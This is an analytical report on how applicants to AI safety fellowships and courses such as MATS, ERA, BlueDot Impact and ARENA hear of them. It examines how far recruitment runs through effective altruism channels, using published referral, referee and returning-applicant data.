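# How applicants to AI safety fellowships hear of them: the referral data since 2023

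## The programs, the channels and the question

AI safety fellowships, bootcamps and introductory courses are training programs for people who want to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They last from a few weeks to a few months. Many ask applicants how they heard of the program, and some publish the answers. The channel an applicant names is the referral source.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, gave AI safety many of its early recruits and much of its early money. When the fellowship MATS began in late 2021, all five members of its pilot group came from one course at EA Cambridge, a local EA group, according to a pilot member on the podcast Into AI Safety. Referral data can help readers judge the claim that recruits now come mostly from outside EA, but only if they know which channels count as EA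 and which moment in an applicant's history each answer describes.

### The programs

In a fellowship, participants do research under a mentor, usually with a stipend. A bootcamp teaches technical skills through intensive exercises. An introductory course is less demanding. Participants read and discuss set material, often online and alongside a job or a degree.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars program) is a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London. According to its home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021. In the summer 2026 round, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers, according to its analysis of its own selection process (MATS, 2026).

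ERA is a ten-week paid fellowship in Cambridge, England, on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023, when it was called the Existential Risk Alliance, it also took fellows in climate, biosecurity and nuclear risk, and fewer than half of that year's 631 applications were for its two AI areas. Its 2023 referral data therefore describe people drawn to existential risk in general.

SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for part-time, remote projects lasting three months. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a four-to-five-week machine-learning engineering bootcamp in London. It planned to accept around 30 people for its autumn 2026 round through an application form, a coding assessment and an interview. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity.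 More than 10,000 people have taken them, according to its *About us* page.

Some people also go from one program to another, so they may well have heard of the second while in the first. MATS suggests that prospective applicants try SPAR for research experience and ARENA for technical skills, and ARENA advertises that its alumni have gone on to MATS.

### The channels and their links to effective altruism

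Some channels carry the EA name: local and university EA groups, EA conferences, and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The movement's website also has an opportunities board, which listed ERA's winter 2026 program as *Fellowship (Winter 2026)* and included "Direct/increased engagement with EA" among its benefits. Conferences spread word of programs less formally. *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the 2023 bootcamp, mentions that several EA organisers approached ARENA during EAGxBerlin, a regional EA conference, about running similar programs with its material.

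Other channels do not have EA in their names but have a documented EA founder, funder or parent body. The clearest case is 80,000 Hours, which publishes career advice, a podcast and a job board. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, set it up with Benjamin Todd in 2011. Another is BlueDot Impact, which traces its history to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. The MATS pilot member on Into AI Safety described the EA Cambridge course as "what's now" BlueDot Impact. The evidence for ARENA is weaker. O'Rourke and McDougall discussed whether "other EA groups" could run similar programs, which places ARENA within the movement in 2023 but does not show who founded or funded it.

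LessWrong needs its own category because its readership overlaps heavily with EA's but includes people who have no interest in the movement. It is a discussion forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more accurately and took up the risks of AI early. The forum is older than the name "effective altruism", and EA did not create it. Around 2023, MATS listed "LessWrong/EA Forum" as a single item among its main advertising channels, along with word of mouth, AI safety Slack workspaces and two job boards.

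University AI safety groups are harder to classify, because a group's name doesn't show who founded or funded it. SPAR began as a project of such groups, and an early program page, *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, lists the organisers as groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. A group counts as EA-linked only where there is evidence that the link exists for that group. Ordinary university channels are easier to classify. For example, C2D3, a data-science centre at Cambridge, posted *ERA*, a notice of the summer 2026 ERA fellowship, and a student who found the fellowship there heard of it through a university.

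Machine-learning social media and podcasts are not part of EA either, though some of the people who post there may be effective altruists. MATS widened its advertising for summer 2023 with a Twitter post, a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and more advertising to AI safety student groups. It reported that it had not yet seen a massive influx from the new sources, so the places where a program advertises are not necessarily where its applicants come from. ARENA's teaching material spread partly through a tweet by the researcher Neel Nanda. The AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution encouraged listeners to apply to MATS, through an address specific to the show, in its introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The host, Nathan Labenz, mentioned that he had donated to MATS, which is a tie to the program but not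 evidence of a tie to EA.

A recommendation from a professor or a researcher at an AI laboratory may come from inside or outside the effective altruism (EA) community. The professor may never have heard of EA, or may advise the university's EA group. Unless a program asks who made the recommendation and how the applicant knows that person, "personal recommendation" cannot be classified as either.

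This classification gives two counts. The narrow count is the share of applicants who cite an EA-named channel, and the wide count also includes those who cite an EA-linked channel.

| Channel | Class | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA groups, EA conferences, EA Forum, EA opportunities board | EA-named | Yes | Yes |
| 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact | EA-linked | No | Yes |
| LessWrong | Own class | No | No; given separately |
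| University AI safety groups | Depends on the group | No | Only with evidence of a link |
| University notices, academic mailing lists, machine-learning social media, AI podcasts | No EA parent | No | No |
| Recommendations from laboratories, professors or friends | Unknown | No | No; given separately |

### One applicant, four measures

Suppose a mathematics student named Ines goes to a meeting of her university's EA group in 2024, where a friend tells her about AI safety and MATS. She does nothing about it that year. In 2025 she takes a BlueDot Impact course. That December she sees an advertisement for the summer 2026 round of MATS on a mailing list for mathematicians, follows the link and applies. On the form she lists her thesis supervisor and her manager from a summer internship as references.

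Her first contact, meaning how she first learned of the program, is the EA group. The term can also mean first contact with the field, which for many people comes earlier and somewhere else. Her final prompt, the message that led her to apply, came from the mailing list. Her prior tie, meaning earlier involvement in AI safety or EA, is the BlueDot course, and the EA group too if she kept going to it. Her references are the supervisor and the manager.

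If MATS asks Ines how she heard of the program, she could truthfully name an EA group, a mailing list, or the course where other participants talked about MATS. Naming the EA group puts her in the narrow count, naming the course puts her only in the wide count, and naming the mailing list leaves her out of both.

The mailing list in the story is real. MATS (2025) advertised its summer 2026 round on DMANET, a list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, using a link tagged with the list's name. Such a tag lets a program record a channel without asking applicants to remember it. But it only records the click, which is close to the final prompt to apply. For Ines, it would record "mailing list" and nothing from the two years before.

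Applicants often hear of a program long before they apply. MATS reports in *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* that 569 of its roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, about 26%, had applied in an earlier round, so they had known of the program since at least then, whatever made them apply again. In its announcement of the winter 2027 fellowship, ERA asks readers to encourage suitable people to apply, saying that a recommendation makes people more likely to apply even if they already know of the fellowship.

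References are easy to confuse with referral sources, since both can involve a recommendation. A referral source is how the applicant heard of the program, whereas a referee recommends the applicant to it. MATS asks for two referees' contact details on its first form and writes to them in the second stage, only for selected candidates. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who applied to several fellowships, had as referees a manager from an internship at an insurance company and a professor from a first-year research project. Those references don't show how yeedrag heard of the fellowships. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts referees by employer, with separate categories for AI safety organisations, academia and industry. Having a referee at an AI safety organisation does suggest a prior tie. That referee may also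 have told the applicant about MATS, but only a separate question could establish whether they did.

### From hearing of a program to a published figure

A published referral figure includes a person only if they heard of the program, applied, and answered the question about how they heard of it. If the figure describes participants, they must also have won a place, and if the program asks the question in a later survey, they must have replied to it. Staff must then group the answers and publish them. The figures therefore leave out people who heard of a program but never applied.

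In its 2023 round, ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, because some applied in more than one area. It interviewed 80 applicants and accepted 31. Seventeen of those fellows later answered a survey about the length of the application form. ERA published one chart of referral sources for applications and another for accepted fellows.

The applicant pool is everyone who applied, and the cohort is the smaller group who took part. One person is about 0.2% of 556 applicants, but 3.2% of 31 fellows and 5.9% of 17 survey respondents. If two or three people in a cohort happened to remember a different channel, the cohort's figures could shift by more than most of the changes anyone would want to detect.

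The unit also matters, because if a program counts applications, someone who applies in three areas can add the same referral source three times. MATS avoided this in its analysis of the summer 2026 round by keeping one record per person, 2,203 in all. The last step, grouping, can remove detail that readers need. ERA's staff summarised their most common sources as personal connections and "various EA community sources", so readers can't work out the narrow and wide counts separately.

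### What a shift would be

The claim that recruits now come mostly from outside EA is about both the current share and, because of the word "now", a change over time. Supporting the first part requires one good figure showing that less than half of a stated group came through a stated list of EA channels. Supporting the second requires at least two figures from comparable questions, and the change could be a fall in either the share or the number of recruits from EA.

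The share of applicants who come through EA channels can fall while their number rises. For example, a program might have 500 applicants in its first year, 300 of them through EA channels, and 2,000 applicants three years later, 400 of them through EA channels. The EA share would drop from 60% to 20% even though the number rose by a third, because other channels grew faster. If applications instead fell from 500 to 250 and EA applicants from 300 to 150, the share would stay at 60% while the number halved. The number is the better measure of whether EA groups still bring people in, and the share is the better guide to a typical recruit's background.

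These programs have grown so fast that readers cannot tell from a percentage without its total whether the number of EA recruits went up or down. BlueDot Impact launched its first AI safety course under that name with 400 participants in 2022, trained 900 people in 2023 as it added other subjects, and trained 3,500 in 2024. MATS had five people in its pilot and later made about 120 offers in one round.

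A change of name can also look like a change in recruitment. When the EA Cambridge course became BlueDot Impact, applicants who named it dropped out of the narrow count but stayed in the wide one, though the course might have reached the same people. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a Substack essay that the EA Forum's team reposted, describes a similar trend among people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Someone who came to AI safety through an EA group in 2021 and has since dropped the label still has an EA group as their first contact.

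## What programs report about how applicants heard of them

The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism (EA) grantmaker that funds work on AI safety and other long-term risks, estimated in September 2023 that 50–60% of its applicants had heard of it through the EA community. In the same year, ERA reported that its applications came most often from EA sources and personal connections. BlueDot Impact traced about 20% of the people it accepted in March 2024 to the EA community and another 15% to 80,000 Hours. MATS has published far more data on its 2026 applicants than any of these organizations has on theirs, but its analyses of that round don't cover how people heard of the program.

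### ERA's 2023 fellowship

ERA published a chart with the full breakdown of referral sources for its 2023 summer fellowship. In the text, it ranked personal connections and EA community sources highest but didn't give percentages or the wording of the question. The most common sources don't necessarily add up to a majority. If there were ten sources, for example, the top two could account for 20% each or 40% each.

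The ranking covers every subject that ERA offered. AI governance drew 167 applications, technical AI safety 127, climate 100, biosecurity 96, miscellaneous topics 86 and nuclear risk 51. The two AI areas account for 294 of the 631 applications, or 47%. ERA did not report referral sources for each subject, so the combined chart could understate or overstate EA's role in AI recruitment. It would understate that role if, for example, AI applicants mostly heard of the fellowship through EA groups and climate applicants mostly through university departments.

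Repeat applications could also distort the chart, though less seriously. The 556 applicants sent 631 applications, so 75 were repeats. A source that brought in 40% of the applicants would account for at most 47% of the applications, even if its applicants sent all 75 repeats.

ERA kept its application form open for 22 days and says it tried hard to promote the fellowship. It planned to start earlier the next year, partly to leave more time for outreach. A short window may favour people already on relevant mailing lists, but ERA has no round with a longer window for comparison.

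ERA also checked whether applicants from some sources were accepted more often than others. For each source, it multiplied the number of applicants by the overall acceptance rate of about 5%, then compared the result with the number of fellows it had accepted from that source. The two matched "fairly closely". This suggests that applicants who came through EA were about as likely to be accepted as other applicants, and that fellows came from a similar mix of sources to the applicant pool.

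With 31 fellows, though, this comparison could reveal only large differences. At a 5% acceptance rate, a source with 100 applications should yield about five fellows, but chance could easily produce anything from one to nine. ERA could have accepted applicants from such a source at nearly twice the average rate, and the result would still have been within the range expected from chance.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's estimate

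The Long-Term Future Fund asks grant applicants how they heard of it. In September 2023 it estimated the breakdown from a brief look at the answers on what it called the top 200 or so applications, which could mean the most recent ones or the strongest. The EA community, in which the fund included the EA Forum, local groups, events and personal connections, accounted for 50–60%. AI safety and EA programs accounted for 10–15%, and the fund's examples were MATS and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which does research and runs fellowships.

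Of the remaining categories, the fund put its own outreach, recommendations from experienced members, and LessWrong and 80,000 Hours combined at 5–10% each. Career advice services, earlier applicants and grantees, and online searches each came to less than 5%. Across all categories, the low ends of the ranges add up to 75% and the high ends to 120%, so the figures can only be rough impressions.

The 50–60% figure is close to a narrow count, except that it includes personal connections, which the fund assigned to the EA community by default and ERA listed separately. The wide count would be higher because it adds 80,000 Hours, but the fund combined 80,000 Hours with LessWrong and gave no figure for either.

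This is weak evidence about fellowships, because people learn of a grantmaker in different ways than they learn of a fellowship. In MATS's report on its summer 2023 program, Rocket, Gil and colleagues write that many fellows applied to the fund for money to continue their research. Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's grantmakers, held a workshop to answer their questions about how it makes decisions. A fellow who attended could truthfully write that they had heard of the fund through MATS, however they had first heard of MATS. The fund is also part of the EA movement, so its applicants probably come through EA more often than a fellowship's do.

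### BlueDot Impact's March 2024 course

BlueDot's figures are the most detailed of the three. They cover its March 2024 AI Alignment course and come from *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, a review of the course's recruitment by a staff member, Jones (2024). The application form asked people where they had heard about the course, and BlueDot sorted the answers into rough categories.

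About 60% of the people whom BlueDot accepted had come on a recommendation:

- 20% came from the EA community broadly.
- 20% came from what Jones calls generic referrals.
- 15% came from 80,000 Hours, through either its website or its career advisers.
- 5% came from MATS, GovAI, the Atlas Fellowship (a program for high-school students) and two producers of online videos, Rational Animations and Rob Miles, all combined.

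Another 8% found the course through a search engine. Jones does not break down the remaining 32% or say how many people applied or took part, so readers cannot turn the percentages into numbers of people.

BlueDot counted people as "recommended" even if they had read about the course on the 80,000 Hours website or heard of it in a video, neither of which would normally count as a personal connection.

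The narrow count for this cohort is 20%. The wide count is at least 35%, or 40% if all the organisations in the last group have EA ties. Both counts are below half, but they exclude the generic referrals, whose EA ties are unknown. If three quarters of those referrals came from people in EA, they would add 15 points to the 35%, for a total of 50%.

Jones writes that recommendations dominated BlueDot's unpaid marketing, particularly those from people in AI safety whom the team already knew. Those recommendations may be the generic referrals or the ones from 80,000 Hours and the video makers.

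#### Applicants compared with participants

Jones reports that about 51% of applications to BlueDot came through a recommendation and 8% through search. Recommended applicants made up 60% of the people accepted, so BlueDot accepted them at about 1.4 times the rate of everyone else.

The differences between individual sources were larger. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants from LessWrong and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, but only 15% of those from Rational Animations and 14% of those from paid LinkedIn advertisements. Staff did not consider the source unless an applicant mentioned it in one of the main answers. Jones suspects that applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours did well because they already shared BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety and had considered how they might contribute.

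These rates also imply that 80,000 Hours supplied less than 15% of applications. Jones describes its 58% acceptance rate as high, and a source with an above-average rate makes up a smaller share of applicants than of the cohort. The share would be about 8% if BlueDot accepted 30% of all applicants and about 12% if it accepted 45%, but Jones does not report the overall rate. He also does not report an acceptance rate for the EA community, so the same calculation is impossible for the narrow count.

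BlueDot's result differs from ERA's, where acceptances roughly followed applications. The programs also selected applicants differently, with ERA using interviews to fill a paid research fellowship and BlueDot relying mainly on answers to three open questions to fill a part-time course.

#### What happened after admission

Jones also tracked how participants from each source did in the course. Among those from LessWrong, 30% submitted a project that BlueDot rated as high quality, compared with 16% of those from 80,000 Hours and 12% to 14% of participants overall. The average dropout rate was 17%. People who had found the course through search had the lowest rate, at 7%, while a third of those from LinkedIn advertisements dropped out. BlueDot rejected many applicants from Rational Animations, but 45% of those it accepted were highly engaged, the highest rate of any source.

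Results like these influence where a program looks for applicants. Jones concluded that BlueDot should put much more effort into the people and organisations that recommended it. A program that does this will draw more of its later applicants from networks it already knows, even if it has no preference for EA.

#### Search and the path to an application

Some applicants did a lot of research before applying. One participant told BlueDot that they had read the curriculum and most of the website, googled BlueDot and found a favourable Reddit thread about the course. Like Ines, that person could have given several truthful answers about how they heard of the course. Jones acknowledges that BlueDot's tracking at the time was not well suited to following people from first hearing of the course to applying, and says the team has since improved it.

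Neither count includes search, because it has no EA parent. But people who type a course's name into Google have already heard of it somewhere. After BlueDot improved its website in early 2024, clicks from Google search rose by 174%. Jones thinks the changes helped, but also notes that BlueDot was running more courses and that public interest in AI safety was growing.

### Programs that publish applicant numbers without sources

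In 2023, MATS said it would publish updated applicant statistics after applications for its summer program closed. Rocket, Gil and colleagues later reported that 461 people had applied and that MATS had accepted 69 of them for its initial training phase. They gave acceptance rates by mentor, which ranged from 0% to 31%, but not by referral source. The following winter, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues again compared acceptance rates by mentor but not by source.

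By 2026 MATS was publishing much more. Its review of fellow selection covers five rounds and consists of 31 analyses. *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* summarises the nine that concern the summer 2026 application process. These examine references, returning applicants, AI-written text and the number of projects people applied to, among other topics. None deals with how applicants heard of MATS, although *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the form collected their earlier involvement in AI safety.

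MATS had nearly five times as many applicants in summer 2026 as in summer 2023. Some of the about 1,700 additional applicants may have come through EA groups that had grown, and others through channels that barely existed in 2023, but the published analyses don't show how many came from either.

ARENA has named the channels it advertised in but not counted the applicants from each. For its September 2025 bootcamp, it selected 31 people from about 280 applications. ARENA says it advertised in "relatively narrow channels" to reach people who already knew something about AI safety. These channels included the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety Slack workspaces and its own mailing list. If many of its applicants came through 80,000 Hours, that would partly reflect where ARENA chose to advertise.

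The first cohort of Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety, drew more than 700 applications. Jacob, one of the organisers, wrote an account of the round but did not say how applicants had heard of the workshop. Jacob thought most of the unsuccessful applications came from people who had not absorbed the field's priorities. This may mean the workshop reached well beyond the usual channels, but a mid-career engineer could also find it on an EA-linked job board and still know little about the field.

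Some programs have not published the kind of report that would normally include a referral breakdown. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 audit of 17 programs, found no retrospective or impact report from LASR Labs, a research program in London, or from the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in AI policy. The audit covered outcomes such as jobs rather than recruitment, but it found that only two of the 17 programs published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Referral figures would also be hard to interpret without a response rate.

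Two other fellowships have publicised their fellows' work. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its Fellows Program since early 2025, and that over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* and *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describe fellows' projects. This information shows prospective applicants what they might achieve, but not how fellows found the programs.

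Most of the recruits are also in the recent rounds. Weronika Żurek, cited in the 2026 audit, estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026 alone. ERA's breakdown of accepted fellows covers 31 people from 2023.

### Universities, social media and AI laboratories

BlueDot and the Long-Term Future Fund gave no separate figures for university courses or for recommendations from AI laboratories. A professor's recommendation could fall under BlueDot's generic referrals, while a notice from a university department probably belongs to the 32% that Jones does not break down. The fund's 5–10% for recommendations from experienced members might include some from laboratory researchers, but the fund did not identify the members.

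In 2023, about 10% of MATS fellows were postdoctoral researchers, and MATS wanted more. It relied on the AI safety community to advertise the program to senior academics, but wrote that the community did not seem to be doing so adequately. This suggests that universities were a minor source of experienced applicants at the time, but MATS gave no count.

Programs report a few small figures for social media. BlueDot's LinkedIn advertisements in March 2024 brought in so few participants that Jones could not analyse them properly, and none met his definition of a strong participant. His preliminary analysis of the next round suggested that LinkedIn advertising had become at least ten times more effective per dollar. Rational Animations and Rob Miles, whose audiences are on video platforms, were among the five sources that together supplied 5% of accepted participants. BlueDot rejected most applicants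 from Rational Animations, so the channel's share of applicants must have been larger than its share of accepted participants.

In May 2026 a former Google employee published a LinkedIn post appealing to people who had been laid off, with a guide to AI safety, and received 27 calls within 24 hours. BlueDot gave the effort a small grant. In the comments on *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post*, someone who appears to work at BlueDot reported five course applications in which the applicant credited the post. The guide had about 2,200 views at the time, which works out to roughly one application for every 440 views. Others may have seen the post and applied later without mentioning it.

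### Programs that send applicants to one another

Some programs refer applicants directly to other programs. In 2023 ERA forwarded candidates to MATS, to CHERI in Switzerland and to the existential risk laboratory at the University of Chicago. It also put many links to other opportunities in its rejection emails, but the links sent some of the emails to spam. Jacob's suggestions for people Lateral Workshop had rejected included SPAR, ARENA, several BlueDot programs, the career advisers at 80,000 Hours and an EA Global conference in New York.

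Such referrals can hide an applicant's earlier contact with EA, as Ines's BlueDot course could have hidden her EA group. They can also hide an earlier contact outside EA. Someone who finds Lateral through an industry contact, is rejected and then hears of SPAR at EA Global will name EA Global as their source when applying to SPAR. The fund's figure of 10–15% for AI safety and EA programs shows that hearing of one opportunity through another was already common among its grant applicants in 2023.

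### The published figures side by side

In the table, a dash means that the published account gives no figure from which to calculate the count.

| Program and round | Source | Question | Group | Narrow count | Wide count | Other information on sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, summer 2023 | ERA | Wording not given | 631 applications from 556 people; 31 accepted fellows | – | – | Personal connections and EA sources most common; acceptances roughly in line with applications |
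| MATS, summer 2023 | Rocket and colleagues | – | 461 applicants; 69 accepted for training | – | – | Selection figures by mentor only |
| Long-Term Future Fund, September 2023 | The fund's own estimate | How applicants heard of the fund | About 200 grant applications | About 50–60%, including personal connections | Higher, but not calculable | AI safety and EA programs 10–15%; LessWrong and 80,000 Hours together 5–10% |
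| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Rocket and colleagues | – | 429 applicants; 63 fellows | – | – | Selection figures by mentor only |
| BlueDot, March 2024, participants | Jones | Where applicants heard about the course | Accepted participants; number not given | 20% | 35–40% | Generic referrals 20%; search 8%; not broken down 32% |
| BlueDot, March 2024, applicants | Jones | Same question | All applications; number not given | – | – | Recommended 51%; search 8%; 80,000 Hours under 15% (calculated) |
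| ARENA, September 2025 | ARENA | – | About 280 applications; 31 selected | – | – | Advertising channels named, without counts |
| MATS, summer 2026 | MATS | – | 2,203 applicants; about 120 offers | – | – | None in the nine analyses of the application process |
| Lateral Workshop, first cohort | Jacob | – | More than 700 applications | – | – | None |

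## What applicants had done before and who vouched for them

No AI safety fellowship appears to have published the share of its applicants who were involved in effective altruism (EA) before applying. The closest data come from an analysis of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026. About 11% of them named a referee at an AI safety organization, and about 26% had applied to MATS before. These figures describe ties to AI safety, which people can have without any connection to EA.

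### Why earlier involvement differs from a referral answer

Asking applicants about earlier involvement can reveal links that their referral answers leave out, such as the BlueDot Impact course that Ines, the mailing-list applicant, took before applying to MATS.

"Personal connections" was one of the most common referral sources in ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023), and this category can hide such links too. ERA's form had an open question about previous experience, which might have revealed the links for some applicants, but ERA did not publish a breakdown of the answers.

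Earlier involvement can also make a community look more important to recruitment than it was. Rocket and colleagues report that, before the winter 2023–24 program, MATS told prospective applicants that its ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had completed the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course, which BlueDot ran. Someone who heard of MATS from a physics professor might have taken the course to prepare and then listed it on the form. Their record would show an EA-linked course before MATS, even though they took it because of MATS.

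Fellowships also create ties that people can use in their next application. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that the program's initial training that summer included Alignment 201, a more advanced course from AI Safety Fundamentals. A fellow who later applied to another program could list that course and name a MATS mentor as a referee. MATS reports that in a 2025 survey of its alumni, 21 of the 123 respondents credited a mentor's reference with helping them, and 24 credited professional connections made through the program. The survey was voluntary, so it probably overrepresents people who did well.

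Ryan Kidd of MATS (2023) wrote in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* that the program's scholars "generally come from AI safety and EA communities". His evidence was a chart of 381 answers to the question "How did you hear about us?" on the interest form for summer 2023. Only 60 people took part in that summer's main research phase, so most of those who answered cannot have been scholars. Someone can also hear of MATS on the EA Forum without being part of the EA community. The statement may well have been true in 2023, but the chart directly shows only where interested people had heard of the program.

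### The MATS analysis and its reliability

MATS selected its summer 2026 fellows in three stages. It screened out applicants who clearly fell short, scored the rest on their experience and skills, and passed the best on to its research streams, each led by one or more mentors. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants passed the first screen and 804 reached the third stage. Mentors ranked 189 people, or 8.6% of all applicants. MATS offered places to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

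The analysis uses ranking as its main measure of success. An applicant counts as ranked if at least one stream put them on its list.

The analysis is best read as a working document. It has no named author, is dated 10 May 2026 and is on a separate website from MATS's own. It is written in the first person, describes software faults the writer ran into and says a note about one of them was "saved to project memory". MATS also labels the overview "generated", which suggests that an AI system wrote at least part of it.

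MATS does not appear to have published the figures under anyone's name. The analysis was meant to inform selection for the autumn 2026 program. The call for applications to that program (MATS, 2026) is consistent with the analysis but does not confirm any of its results.

The figures below come from the tables because some of the written conclusions contradict them. For example, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants with bachelor's degrees, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35% over five rounds. The basic totals do agree with one another, since the same page counts 2,210 completed applications and removing seven duplicates leaves 2,203.

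### Referees

Each applicant could name up to two referees. An AI system sorted the referees into eight types by where they worked. MATS counted 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization, 772 with an academic in AI or machine learning, and 324 with someone in the AI industry. An applicant with two referees could be counted in two of these groups.

Mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization. They ranked 11.3% of those with an academic referee in AI or machine learning and 10.2% of those with a referee in the AI industry. All three rates are above the overall rate of 8.6%.

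Part of the difference comes from missing references. People whom MATS rejected early often had no references on file. The analysis found no references it could sort for 412 applicants, and mentors ranked only three of these applicants. Most of the 412 were no longer in the process by the time a mentor could have considered them, so including them in the comparison group makes almost any type of referee look helpful.

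The first screen does not explain all of the missing references. It removed 212 people, so at least 200 of the 412 applicants without references had passed it. Some of those who passed may never have finished the application.

The published counts allow a fairer comparison among only the 1,791 applicants with at least one referee on file. Mentors ranked 186 of them, or 10.4%. For each type of referee, the last column of the table compares applicants who had that type with applicants who had only other types.

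| Type of referee | Applicants | Ranked | Share ranked | Difference from all other applicants, in points (MATS) | Difference from other applicants with a referee, in points (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 49 | 19.6% | +12.4 | +10.7 |
| Government or policy organization | 147 | 18 | 12.2% | +3.9 | +2.0 |
| Academia, AI or machine learning | 772 | 87 | 11.3% | +4.1 | +1.6 |
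| Academia, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 23 | 10.3% | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| AI industry | 324 | 33 | 10.2% | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Academia, other science and engineering | 444 | 43 | 9.7% | +1.4 | −0.9 |
| Other industry | 296 | 13 | 4.4% | −4.8 | −7.2 |

The apparent advantage of having a referee in the AI industry disappears, and the advantage of having an academic referee in AI or machine learning shrinks to less than two points. Most of the advantage of having a referee at an AI safety organization remains. The analysis also includes a claim that references from government and policy organizations "skew negative", but applicants with these references did better than average in both comparisons.

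These differences don't show that the referees caused the rankings. Someone with a referee at an AI safety organization has probably worked or studied there, and may have better research experience as a result. But mentors could read the references, so praise from a researcher they knew might have influenced them directly.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The interviewees gave little weight to general academic recommendations, since "every professor says their students are brilliant", but a great deal to assessments from AI safety researchers they knew. The interviews were about jobs, but the findings may also apply to fellowships, since many mentors work at the same kinds of organizations.

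Applicants who know about this preference have a reason to name an AI safety researcher. They may also use the same referees for several programs. yeedrag found that applicants could reuse their MATS references when applying to the Astra Fellowship, a Berkeley program that works with MATS. A person's choice of referees may therefore reflect what they think fellowships want in general more than how they heard of any one fellowship.

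#### What the referees show about recruitment

People with a referee at an AI safety organization made up 11% of all applicants and 26% of those whom mentors ranked. The other 74% of ranked applicants, 140 people, had no such referee on file. This suggests that most successful applicants had not yet worked closely with anyone at such an organization, or at least had not asked them for a reference.

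These 140 people were not necessarily new to the field. A student can spend two years in an AI safety group, take a BlueDot course and still name two professors as referees. The categories are also imprecise. A professor who researches AI safety would probably count as an academic, and a safety researcher at Anthropic could count as working either in the AI industry or at an AI safety organization. The 11% is probably a low estimate of the share of applicants who had ties to the field.

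The figure could overstate or understate referees' ties to EA. Only some AI safety organizations have EA founders or funders, and a referee at one that does may have no interest in the movement. An economics professor who advises an EA group, meanwhile, would count as an ordinary academic.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the program's previous cohort, of whom 32, or 37%, had a referee at an AI safety organization. Their mentors later gave them an average score of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other fellows. However, having such a referee did not help predict a fellow's score once MATS accounted for its own application reviews. The reviewers had already considered each applicant's motivation to work on AI safety, and may have picked up the same information from the rest of the form.

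### People who had applied before

MATS reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants (86 of 567) but 6.2% of first-timers (102 of 1,633). Returning applicants therefore made up nearly half of the people mentors ranked.

Returning applicants had an advantage both before and during the mentors' review. According to the analysis, 49% of returning applicants (278) and 31% of first-timers (513) reached the third stage in MATS's largest track, which covers experimental research. Mentors then ranked 25.9% of those returning applicants and 14.6% of those first-timers.

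The table does not support the written conclusion that most of the gap arose in the earlier stages and that mentors did not see the two groups "very differently". Returning applicants in this track were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach the third stage, and those who reached it were about 1.8 times as likely to be on a mentor's list as first-timers who did. The gap in ranking rates was 11 percentage points among applicants who reached the third stage, compared with 9 in the whole pool.

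The third-stage percentages are less certain than the overall ones. The experimental track had 791 people at this stage in the analysis of returning applicants, but 638 in the analysis of the stages. The number ranked by mentors is 147 in both. If the 791 include people who had not applied to the track, the true ranking rate is higher for at least one of the groups, and the ratio between the two rates could also be different.

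By the third stage, the two groups had similar average application scores (2.51 for returning applicants and 2.44 for first-timers), so something the scores did not capture must explain most of the mentors' preference for returning applicants. Returning applicants might have had a better idea of which mentors to choose, or mentors might have remembered them. There is also self-selection, since people who came close the first time have more reason to try again.

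A previous application is a weak sign of ties to a community. It shows that the applicant already knew of MATS, but someone MATS rejected in 2024 may have had no contact with the field since. Other returning applicants may be former fellows with much closer ties, since by one count about 10% of each MATS cohort has been through the program before. The form recorded only whether people had applied before, not in which round or with what result.

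Returning applicants also complicate referral data. They may have named the message that prompted them to apply again, which would reflect MATS's recent advertising, or the way they first heard of MATS, which would reflect recruitment in an earlier year.

### The amount of earlier involvement

MATS also asked applicants to tick the ways they had been involved in AI safety, such as through a structured course or a research program. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number they ticked barely predicted whether a mentor would rank them.

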